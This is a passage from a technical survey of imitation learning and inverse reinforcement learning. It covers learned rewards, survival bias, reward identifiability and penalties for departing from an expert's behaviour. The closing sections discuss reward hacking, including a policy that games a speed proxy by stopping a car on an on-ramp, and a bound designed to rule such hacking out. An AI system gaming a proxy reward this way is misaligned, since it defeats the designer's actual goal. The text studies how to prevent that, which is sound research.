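"Clipped" and "bounded" describe how the expert's actions stayed within range. DRIL helped most when cloning was weak, but every learner in the table got much worse by the end of training. Petrazzini and Antonelo chose the best checkpoint by the game's real score, which would not be available to a designer who needs imitation because there is no reward. They trained each configuration only once, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

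The Beta learner's reward often stayed at +1 even after the car had left the track. A constant reward doesn't show which action is better, but the reinforcement learning updates still move the policy away from the clone. Larger ensembles and changes to the reward did not stop the decline.

The formula for disagreement may contribute to the problem. For continuous actions, Petrazzini and Antonelo use aᵀΣa, where a lists the steering and pedal commands and Σ measures how the five policies' recommended commands vary. If the agent's commands are all zero, this quantity is zero however much the policies disagree, so the agent earns +1 in every state, on or off the track.

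### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The sign of a reward can also affect behaviour, regardless of what the expert did. In many tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls or reaches a goal, and the learner receives no further reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that this creates a survival bias. GAIL's reward −ln(1 − D) is always positive, so every extra step raises the learner's total reward, while the alternative ln D is always negative, so every extra step lowers it.

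Suppose a discriminator has learned nothing and always outputs ½. With γ = 0.99 and the positive reward, a walking robot that stays up for 100 steps collects 44, and one that falls after 10 steps collects 6.6. With the negative reward they collect −44 and −6.6, so falling early is better. Kostrikov and colleagues trained the one-legged Hopper with the positive reward and an untrained discriminator that always output ½. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed cloning without using any demonstrations. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

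When the expert finishes quickly, the positive reward can favour a longer path. In another of their examples, the expert moves from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal, while a learner goes back from the middle to the start once before finishing. The move from start to middle makes up half of both paths, so the ideal discriminator gives it ½. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's path but a quarter of the learner's, so it gets ⅔. Only the learner moves back, so that move gets 0. The rewards −ln(1 − D) are then 0.69, 1.10 and 0, and the learner's path earns 2.44 in total, compared with 1.78 for the expert's. As long as the discriminator stays fixed, going back and forth forever earns about 35.

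AIRL's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), still has the bias even though it can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the learner may end episodes early to avoid them.

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by adding an explicit "finished" state to the end of both the expert's and the learner's runs. The discriminator then learns a reward for that state, which the program would otherwise implicitly set to zero. Even a small reward has a large effect because the learner stays in that state forever. At γ = 0.99, 0.01 per step adds about 1 to the return. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the uncorrected positive reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method soon learned to imitate them.

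Fixed rewards can have the same bias. Random expert distillation gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, which favours long episodes. DRIL's raw variance penalty makes every reward zero or negative. Brantley and colleagues suspect that this teaches the learner to end episodes early, which may explain why the ±1 version scored higher. But a reward that is almost always +1 has the opposite bias. In the racing game, completing the lap ends the episode, so the car collects more reward by not finishing. SQIL sets the reward to zero after an episode ends. Reddy and colleagues found that it still worked both in tasks where ending the episode is bad, such as walking, and in tasks where success ends the episode, such as landing.

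### Imitating movement without knowing the actions

Recordings of human movement show the positions of the joints but not the forces that moved them. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares pairs of consecutive states instead of state-action pairs. Its method, adversarial motion priors, uses a discriminator to distinguish the pairs in the recordings from those produced by a simulated character. The discriminator receives joint rotations and speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the motion of the pelvis, but no information about the task.

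The discriminator learns to output 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the character's, with a squared-error loss. The style reward is

r_style = max( 0, 1 − ¼ (D − 1)² )

so outputs of 1, 0 and −1 earn 1, 0.75 and 0. A separate task reward covers what the character should achieve, for example moving in a given direction at a given speed, and each reward has a weight of 0.5. The character's body may not be able to reproduce an actor's movements exactly, but the style reward can still favour similar ones.

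The combination produced behaviour that no single recording contained. A humanoid trained on separate clips of walking and punching learned to walk up to a target and punch it. When the researchers added clips of people getting up, it learned to recover from falls, and it learned on its own to roll forward as it fell to get up faster.

The recordings also limit what the character can do. Peng and colleagues trained humanoids to move at target speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second. With clips of walking, jogging and running, the normalised task return was 0.90 out of 1. It fell to 0.46 with walking clips alone, because the character never learned to run, and to 0.63 with running clips alone, because the character could not move slowly enough. Using more varied recordings solved the problem without changing the weights. Characters trained without recordings did about as well on several tasks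 but moved much less naturally.

Matching states still depends on which parts of the state the discriminator receives. When Peng and colleagues removed the joint speeds from its inputs, a character learning to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead. A character learning a front flip often shuffled forwards to avoid falling. Survival bias may explain the shuffling, since the style reward was never negative and a fall usually ended the episode.

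Methods that make the character follow one recording frame by frame usually reproduced it more accurately than training with the discriminator did. For walking, the average position error was 1.8 cm with frame-by-frame tracking and 3.0 cm with the discriminator. But with the discriminator, nobody has to choose which clip the character should follow at each moment.

All these results come from simulation. Each character needed 100 to 300 million steps at 30 steps per second, or 39 to 116 days of non-stop movement. A physical robot could hardly learn this way from scratch, so a policy would have to learn the motion in simulation and then perform it on a real body.

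### Using demonstrations to guide exploration

Mixing imitation with a task reward is also useful when the task reward is sparse. If a robot earns nothing until it has made ten correct choices in a row among four actions, random exploration succeeds about once in a million attempts. Demonstrations can reward the steps along the way. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018) add the distance between occupancy measures to the objective, so that training looks for the policy with the largest value of

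expected return − λ × distance(d_π, d_E)

*Policy Gradient from Demonstration and Curiosity* (Chen and Xu, 2020) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the distance. As in GAIL, a discriminator estimates it, and the matching term becomes an extra reward of λ ln D. Where the demonstrations don't help, a third reward encourages the learner to explore transitions it cannot yet predict. Chen and Xu tested the method on three grid worlds, including one where the learner had to pick up a key and open a door before reaching the goal. Each task had a single demonstration and gave a reward only at the goal. They report efficient exploration and high returns on all three. ln D suits these tasks because it is biased towards short episodes and the aim is to reach the goal quickly.

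Mixed rewards also suit driving, because recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of recovering from danger. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu et al., Waymo, 2022) combines imitation with reinforcement learning to make driving policies more robust in difficult situations.

### How strongly to imitate an imperfect expert

The best weight on imitation can change during training. A learner with a sparse task reward may never find the goal if the weight is too low, but if it is too high, the learner keeps copying the expert's mistakes after it could have done better. Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, explain why a constant penalty for deviating from the expert causes this second problem. At the policy with the highest return, a small change in behaviour has no first-order effect on the return, but if the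 expert is imperfect, a small change towards the expert generally reduces the penalty. The best policy for the combined objective is therefore usually not the best policy for the task.

The road-and-ditch example puts numbers on this. The expert spends 91.0% of discounted time on the road because it occasionally swerves, and the ideal driver never leaves the road. Suppose each step on the road earns 1, and the objective is the average reward minus λ times the chi-squared divergence between the state distributions of learner and expert. If the learner spends a share x of its time on the road, the objective is

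x − λ (x − 0.910)² / 0.082

When the penalty weight λ is below about 0.45, the best policy never swerves. At λ = 1, it spends 95.1% of its time on the road. At λ = 10, it spends only 91.4% of its time there and deliberately swerves almost as often as the expert does by accident.

Jing and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit. In round k, training looks for a higher return subject to

distance(d_π, d_E) ≤ d_k

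along with a cap on how far the policy can change in one round. As long as the learner stays within the limit, only the task reward shapes its behaviour. If no small step satisfies both conditions, the learner ignores the task reward for that round and moves closer to the expert. In the toy example, the ideal driver's chi-squared divergence from the expert is 0.099, so a limit of 0.1 allows perfect driving.

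Nobody knows the right limit for a real task in advance, so Jing and colleagues start with a tight one and loosen it by a fixed percentage each round, so that d_{k+1} = (1 + ε) d_k. On simulated control tasks, they report consistent improvements over other ways of combining demonstrations with a task reward. The schedule depends on the task reward being correct, because the limit eventually becomes too loose to keep the policy near the expert.

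## Why demonstrations do not settle what the expert wants

A reward can reproduce an expert's behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong answer in a situation that the recordings don't contain. Suppose the expert in the road-and-ditch example never swerves, and γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 per step on the road and 0 in the ditch explains this behaviour, but so does a reward of 1 on the road and −100 in the ditch. A relaxed driver, who has the first reward, and an anxious driver, who has the second, would produce identical recordings.

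Now someone offers both drivers a shortcut that earns a bonus of 10 but carries a one-off 5% risk of landing in the ditch at the next step. Both value staying on the road from the next step onwards at 0.99 × 100 = 99. The relaxed driver values the ditch at 0 and accepts, because the expected loss is 0.05 × 99, or about 5. The anxious driver values the ditch at −9,900 and refuses, because the expected loss is 0.05 × 9,999, or about 500.

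More recordings of the old road would not help predict the choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward partially identifiable if several candidate rewards remain even with unlimited data.

### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

The simplest such change is to add the same constant to every reward. If the task never ends, this changes the return of every policy by the same amount. If episodes can end early, it can change which policy is best, because of the survival bias described earlier. The scale of the reward also can't be recovered from an expert who always acts optimally, since doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged.

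Potential shaping is a more general change. It takes any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Along a run, the potential of each later state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and with discounting the two cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no policy can influence the starting state s₀. Adding a constant c is the special case in which Φ is −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

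A shaped reward can look very different from the original. If Φ is 0 on the road and 50 in the ditch, the relaxed driver still gets a reward of 1 for keeping the lane, but now gets 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5 for swerving and −0.5 for each step in the ditch. The later penalties cancel almost all of the 50.5, so swerving at once is still worth 1 in total, while staying on the road is worth 100. Someone who looked only at the reward for each step might wrongly conclude that the driver enjoys swerving.

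Demonstrations constrain the reward even less in states the expert never visits. Skalse and colleagues show that, if the expert is optimal, the reward there can be almost anything as long as no action that leads there becomes attractive. The reward for being in the ditch could be 1,000 per step if the penalty for swerving were 100,000. The driver would still lose 1,000 overall by swerving, so the recordings would look the same.

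### What a noisy expert reveals

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than a perfect one, provided that the learner knows how mistakes depend on the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the maximum causal entropy model with a known noise level λ, where larger values mean more random behaviour. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward explains the expert's policy π and has v as its value function:

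r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The policy does not restrict v. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward has 500 unknown numbers. The policy provides only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 unknowns remain free.

Suppose a driver swerves with probability 0.001, has no choice of action in the ditch, and has a noise level of 1. One choice of v gives a reward of 0.069 on the road, whichever action the driver takes, and 0 in the ditch. Setting v to zero everywhere gives about 0 for keeping the lane, −6.9 for swerving, and 0 in the ditch. The driver wants to stay out of the ditch under the first reward, but under the second only dislikes turning the wheel and doesn't mind the ditch.

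Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a matching result for tasks with a fixed length, including those with continuous states and actions. Two rewards produce the same behaviour in this model exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes to the rewards for state-action pairs that the expert has no chance of reaching. The reward does not affect which pairs are unreachable, because a noisy expert may take any action.

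When the reward is a weighted sum of features, some changes to the weights may have no effect on behaviour. For the commuters with two routes, adding the same amount to both weights changed nothing. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the same changes are harmless whatever the true weights are, so a designer who can simulate the task can look for them before recording any demonstrations. If there are none and the expert fits the model, the squared error in the weights eventually shrinks as 1/n with n demonstrations. In their error measure, errors in weights that hardly affect behaviour count for little.

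If the reward depends only on the state, knowing the noise level also fixes the reward's scale, which in principle distinguishes the relaxed driver from the anxious one. But with λ = 1, the model predicts that the relaxed driver swerves with probability about 10⁻⁴³ per step and the anxious one with probability about 10⁻⁴³⁴², so nobody will ever see either of them swerve. At λ = 20, the relaxed driver would swerve about once in 220 steps and the anxious one still practically never, so a modest set of recordings would be enough to distinguish them.

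### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result when used. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data, including an expert's demonstrations, contain enough information to find an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. An optimal driver stays on the old road under both the relaxed and the anxious reward.

Rewards that explain an expert's behaviour equally well in one environment can favour different behaviour in another. If a reward can depend on the next state, we can learn only its average over the possible next states from the expert's policy. Suppose a bridge leads to A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for A and −10 for B then lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0 for both. If roadworks raise the probability of A to 90%, crossing the bridge is worth 8 on average under the first rewards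 but still 0 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom can be unlimited. For every state and action whose transition probabilities change, one can choose a reward that fits the original data but has any desired average in the new environment. For example, a simulator of dry roads contains no case in which a car steers to stay in its lane but slides into the ditch. The data therefore don't constrain the reward for that transition, which matters when the car drives on an icy road. The result relies on rewards that can depend on the next state, but rewards that depend only on state and action have a similar problem.

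Suppose a learner infers the shaped reward from before and stores it as 50.5 for swerving, 1 for keeping the lane and −0.5 in the ditch. The road authority then installs a guard rail that returns 99 of every 100 swerving cars to the road. Under the stored reward, swerving at every step is now worth about 2,500 and keeping the lane 100, so a newly trained driver swerves constantly. Under the relaxed driver's reward, constant swerving is worth only about 50, compared with 100 for keeping the lane. If the learner had stored how the reward depends on the next state, a swerve that ended on the road would earn only 1, and the shaping would have stayed harmless.

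### AIRL and rewards that depend only on the state

In 2018, Fu, Luo and Levine proposed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to learn rewards that survive such changes. AIRL trains a discriminator, as GAIL does, but builds it around the expression

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h can absorb potential-based shaping, and the program keeps g as the reward. Since g depends only on the state, it cannot reward the act of swerving.

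The formula from Cao and colleagues shows when this works. Suppose two state-only rewards explain the same noisy expert, and let w be the difference between their value functions. The rewards then differ by w(s) minus γ times the average of w over the next states. Neither reward depends on the action, so this average must be the same for every action. On the road, one action leads to the road and the other to the ditch, so w must be the same in both states. The two rewards can then differ only by a constant, so the inferred reward stays correct when someone installs a guard rail.

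The argument can fail even in a simple environment. Suppose a robot on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step. Each move changes the colour of its square, so adding 100 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 100/γ from every white one doesn't affect its behaviour. Cao and colleagues use this kind of alternation in one of their proofs. If the robot can later stand still, the altered rewards will make it stay on a black square, even if the expert's goal was a white one.

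Fu, Luo and Levine tested whether a learned reward still works after conditions change. After learning the rewards, they moved the wall of a maze and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. New policies trained with a reward that depended only on the state solved the changed maze almost as well as policies trained with the true reward. The disabled robot also learned to move with this kind of reward, though less well than with the true one. Rewards that could also depend on the action transferred poorly.

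These tests suited the method because the true rewards depended mainly on the robot's position or movement. A reward that includes fuel use or wear depends on actions, so a state-only function cannot represent it. The theory also assumes that training reaches the ideal discriminator, which is doubtful in practice. When Diwan and colleagues trained new policies on AIRL's final rewards, the policies did poorly on both Half-Cheetah and Hopper, even though the robots had not changed.

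### Watching the expert in more than one environment

A learner can observe the expert in a different environment instead of restricting the reward. If a guard rail always kept the car out of the ditch, a driver who only wants to avoid the ditch would swerve half the time, since both actions would have the same effect. A driver who dislikes swerving would still swerve only once in a thousand steps.

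Cao and colleagues prove that observing an expert in two environments is enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ sufficiently. The expert must have the same reward and a known noise level in both, and the learner must know the transition probabilities. Observing two experts with the same reward but different discount factors can also determine the reward up to a constant, because the experts weigh immediate and future rewards differently. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

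Observing the driver under a deadline can replace observing the driver in the other environment. At the last step, there is no future to consider, so the driver's choice depends only on how much the driver likes each action in itself. One step earlier, the choice also depends on how the driver values spending one step in the ditch. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these changes in behaviour determine the reward up to a constant. They assume that the reward function doesn't change over time and that the learner knows any final reward.

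If the reward may change over time, the deadline no longer helps, because a different reward at each step can explain any policy. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) narrow the choice in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* by looking for the explanation with the fewest reward changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extends each period for as long as one fixed reward can explain it, and provably finds the minimum number of changes. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose a single reward and studies how accurately a learner can estimate it. Both rules make the answer unique, but the true reward need not satisfy either.

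### Goals and mistakes

All these results assume a known link between what the expert wants and what the expert does. Real people procrastinate, misjudge risks and act out of habit, so it is natural to try to learn this link from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that this cannot work without further assumptions. Their argument treats behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into actions. At least three pairs explain the driver who never swerves:

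| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best action | Prefers the road |
| Chooses the worst action | Prefers the ditch |
| Always keeps the lane | Anything, including zero |

All three pairs predict the same actions. Recordings from other environments don't help tell the pairs apart either, because a long enough list of habits can match those recordings too.

Preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, does not identify what the expert wants. One minus sign turns a perfect planner into a perfectly bad one and another reverses the reward, so the absurd pair is almost as simple as the sensible one. The pair with fixed habits may even be simpler than the truth, because it only has to describe what a person does, while a correct account has to describe both their values and their biases. As Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability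 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the impossibility theorems show that a learner that prefers the planner and reward to be jointly simple always admits degenerate solutions of this kind.

Skalse and Abate accept that a program that only imitates the expert doesn't need the expert's true intentions, as long as the inferred reward helps it to imitate. The distinction still matters to someone who wants the program to decide about the shortcut, or to do what the driver wants without the driver's mistakes.

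Another reply is to learn the planner separately. If researchers give people tasks with known rewards, they can observe which mistakes people make and use them to interpret behaviour when the reward is unknown. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in two steps and met significant practical challenges. The approach also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks.

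Assuming that the expert is usually competent is enough to reject the planner that always chooses the worst action. This assumption can still be reasonable, but the theorem shows that it has to come from somewhere other than the recordings.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

Most IRL methods assume that the expert acts optimally apart from some simple noise. Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely correct, so it is important to know how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the standard models to be robust to a given error.

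If the learner assumes a noise level of 1 when the driver's true level is 10, it infers a difference in reward between road and ditch that is ten times too small. This error doesn't change the ranking of policies on the old road, but it matters once the program has to weigh the ditch against something measured separately, like the shortcut's bonus of 10.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can have a similar effect. For the driver who swerves with probability 0.001, a learner that assumes γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 infers a reward difference between road and ditch of 0.77 instead of 0.069, because a driver who looks less far ahead would need a larger difference to avoid the ditch as reliably.

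People may not discount at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research in which people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays. People are also often sensitive to risk, whereas most IRL methods assume people care only about averages. Chan and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

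A learner can also be wrong about which options the expert had. If a commuter doesn't use a new bridge because they have never heard of it, a program that assumes they know about it will infer that they dislike it. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found that such errors are catastrophic in some cases.

### Rankings and gambles

Besides demonstrating a task, people can provide evidence about a reward by comparing two recorded runs and saying which is better. In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked, imperfect demonstrations. It fits a reward function that gives better-ranked behaviour a higher total reward.

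A learner can use ranked demonstrations to find a policy better than the best one demonstrated. Suppose three drivers spend 17%, 54% and 91% of discounted time on the road, and a judge ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward for being on the road explains the ranking, and the policy that maximizes it never leaves the road, while imitating the best driver would also copy that driver's occasional swerves off it.

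But a ranking shows only which run is better, not by how much. The relaxed and anxious rewards rank all complete runs on the old road identically, because under both, a run is better the later the car enters the ditch. Even a perfect judge's ranking of every possible run on that road would therefore not settle whether to take the shortcut.

Judges who make mistakes can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues analyse a common model in which the judge prefers run 2 to run 1 with probability

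exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and β is a known number that is higher for more reliable judges. If the judge prefers run 2 in 73% of repeated comparisons, the returns differ by about 1/β. The size of the difference can be read from the error rate only if mistakes follow this formula exactly and the judge compares the same pair many times.

Questions about gambles also reveal size, even when the expert makes no mistakes. The relaxed driver would accept the shortcut with up to about a 10% risk of the ditch, and the anxious driver only up to about 0.1%, so asking at what risk a driver would refuse tells the two apart. The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data in a fixed environment.

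| Evidence | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Runs by an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the visited states |
| Runs by an expert with known noise | Potential shaping, how an average reward divides among next states, rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Error-free rankings of complete runs | At least the scale, potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, rewards for unreachable transitions |
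| Error-free choices between gambles over complete runs | Only the three items in the row above |
| Comparisons of run fragments with known noise | Only rewards for impossible transitions |

The last row requires very flexible comparisons, including between a single step and no step. A person might find such questions hard to answer.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Another way to handle ambiguity is to keep the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible reward set, and to shrink it with more evidence. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this with several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. Each demonstrator comes with a declared limit ε on how far their return falls short of the best possible. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within their limit:

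best average reward − demonstrator's average reward ≤ ε

To give ε a fixed meaning, the rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the only demonstrator is the expert who spends 91% of discounted time on the road. If the expert's loss is limited to 0.1, the road's share of the total reward can be anything from 0.44 to 1. This range includes equal rewards for road and ditch, and some rewards that slightly favour the ditch. With a limit of 0.05, the road's share cannot exceed 0.78. This would exclude the relaxed driver's reward, under which the expert loses 0.09 by swerving. Tightening the limit therefore excludes more rewards, but it can also exclude the true one.

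If the limits are correct, adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards and never removes a correct one. Kim and colleagues also prove that every feasible reward makes the optimal policy nearly optimal if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the optimal occupancy measure and their limits are small. They show that the same can hold when all the demonstrators are poor, if together they cover enough of the task and their declared limits are close to their actual losses.

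They tested both cases on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden portals that serve as shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew only one portal, so none was close to optimal. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy when both are scored by the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
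|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL tends to reward whatever the demonstrators do most often. When each demonstrator knows a different portal, most of them walk past any given portal, so the method learns little about that portal's value. Ranking doesn't help here because the demonstrators are about equally good.

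Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to score arithmetic solutions, using five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct solution higher than a nearly correct one in 75% of cases. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would achieve.

The feasible set may still contain a reward that is the same everywhere, so choosing a reward requires a further rule. Kim and colleagues pick the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be worse. Lazzati and Metelli choose a central point of the set. Limits on how far a demonstrator falls short of the best return are harder to set, because nobody can calculate that shortfall without knowing the reward. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them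 while watching performance on a validation set, which requires an independent way to measure performance.

### Demonstrators who are less capable than the robot

A skilled person may give poor demonstrations because of the equipment. Many joysticks can move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, although the arm could move along all of them at once. A program that doesn't account for the joystick may infer that the expert dislikes diagonal movement. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, try to have the robot pursue the expert's goal without copying the expert's limitations.

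They ignore the recorded actions and learn how close each state is to the goal. A state that the expert reached k steps before the end gets a proximity of δᵏ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The reward for a step is the increase in proximity:

r(s, s′) = f(s′) − f(s)

Without discounting, the rewards along a run add up to the final proximity minus the initial one, so wandering adds nothing to the total. Discounting favours reaching the goal sooner.

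An earlier method of this kind pushed the proximity of every state the learner visited towards zero, which discouraged the learner from leaving the expert's route. Li and colleagues instead give intermediate values to the states the learner passes through between two familiar states. To find familiar states, they run the proximity network several times with random parts switched off, and treat a state as familiar if the outputs vary no more than they do on the expert's states. For example, a state halfway between one 20 steps from the goal and one 10 steps from it gets a proximity of δ¹⁵. Early in training, the method often uses zero instead, because the estimates are still unreliable.

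In a small grid world, the expert could move only horizontally and vertically, and always followed the top row and then the right-hand column. The learner could also move diagonally. The new method found the diagonal route, while cloning, GAIL and the earlier proximity method stayed on the demonstrated path. In a maze where the expert could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, the new method succeeded every time, while GAIL succeeded 69% of the time and cloning 12%. The new method needed 100 steps on average, compared with 113 for the earlier proximity method.

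Li and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation to pick up an object, using demonstrations made with a joystick that moved one axis at a time. On a real arm, the policy finished in 12 seconds, while a cloned policy took 100.

The method needs a task with a clear goal state, and it assumes that the expert would have taken a faster route if the controls had allowed. An expert who steers a robot arm around a glass of water may take the same kind of detour as one whose joystick cannot move diagonally. If the recordings never show what happens when the arm hits the glass, the learned reward does not penalize hitting it.

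## Limiting departures from expert states while optimising another reward

A policy that optimises a reward without restraint may end up in the situations where that reward is wrong, whether the reward comes from demonstrations or from an engineer. Designers can reduce this risk by subtracting a penalty for departing from a base policy whose behaviour they already accept, such as a clone of the expert. An action-level penalty applies when the learner chooses actions with different probabilities from the base policy's. An occupancy penalty applies when it visits states, or state-action pairs, at different rates.

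### The two penalties on the road and in the ditch

In the road-and-ditch example, let the base policy be the expert who swerves with probability 0.001, and let the learner swerve with probability 0.05. On the road, the KL divergence of the learner's action probabilities from the expert's is

0.05 ln(0.05/0.001) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.999) = 0.196 − 0.048 = 0.148 nats

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. In the ditch both drivers act alike, so the divergence there is zero. The usual penalty averages over the states the learner visits, and the learner spends only 16.8% of discounted time on the road:

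average action KL = 0.168 × 0.148 + 0.832 × 0 = 0.025 nats

The same two drivers have very different state distributions:

state KL = 0.168 ln(0.168/0.910) + 0.832 ln(0.832/0.090) = −0.28 + 1.85 = 1.57 nats

chi-squared = 0.742²/0.910 + 0.742²/0.090 = 0.60 + 6.11 = 6.71

The KL divergence over state-action pairs is 1.59 nats, the sum of the state KL and the average action KL. The action-level penalty therefore leaves out more than 98% of this divergence.

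With γ = 0.99, a driver who swerves at the first step is in the ditch for 99% of discounted time. The action KL for the swerve is ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, but that step makes up only 1% of discounted time, so the average action KL is 0.069. At γ = 0.999 it would be 0.007. A longer horizon therefore lowers the average action-level penalty for a single irreversible mistake.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulator where a policy chooses insulin doses for a diabetic patient. A policy whose doses stayed close to the base policy's, but tended to be slightly lower, let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Text generation is an exception because the two kinds of KL penalty coincide there.

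### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the imperfect measure that training optimises instead. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount on other pairs.

One simulator contains a few autonomous cars among human drivers near a motorway on-ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained only on the proxy stops an autonomous car permanently on the on-ramp. Motorway traffic then moves faster because no cars merge, but the cars behind the stopped one wait indefinitely.

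Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy. A mediocre policy that still beats the base policy does not count, so a poor base policy makes hacking easier to avoid. Earlier, in 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues tried to define unhackable proxies, but found that such a proxy essentially has to be a multiple of the true reward.

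The correlation compares rewards step by step, so it can be low even for a harmless proxy. For example, the relaxed driver's reward is 1 on the road and 0 in the ditch, while the shaped version gives 50.5 for swerving and −0.5 per step in the ditch. Both rank all policies identically, but their correlation over the expert's states and actions is only 0.28. This can affect rewards inferred from demonstrations, which may contain such shaping.

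### A lower bound on the true return

Write J for the expected return multiplied by 1 − γ, R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, and σ for the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(J(π, R) − J(base, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ (J(π, R̃) − J(base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √( (1 − r²) χ²(d_π‖d_base) ) ]

The left side is the improvement in true return, which nobody can observe. The right side contains the improvement in proxy return minus a penalty for changing the occupancy measure.

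The theorem requires r to be the exact correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and both rewards must vary under that policy. The learner may visit only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, though Laidlaw and colleagues say it extends easily to infinite sets. If both rewards depend only on the state, the same bound holds with state distributions in place of state-action distributions. The base policy doesn't have to be good, and the proxy doesn't have to be accurate outside the base policy's distribution.

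The proof rescales the true reward and the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, giving Z and Z̃ respectively. The part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward, Z̃ − rZ, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the base policy to the learner changes any function's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy. The learner's average of Z̃ − rZ is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

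Dropping the constants leaves the objective for training:

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(d_π‖d_base), with λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²)

The right side of the bound is zero for the base policy, so the policy that maximises the right side cannot have a lower true return than the base policy. This rules out reward hacking if training finds the maximum and uses the right r. Measuring r without knowing the true reward is a separate problem, and it may not be possible.

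The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². That factor is 0.27 when the correlation r is 0.5 and 0.63 when r is 0.9. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct a task in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, yet the bound isn't positive for any policy. For every r, they also construct a task in which maximising the bound gives the best policy under the true reward.

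### Why action-level penalties have no such bound

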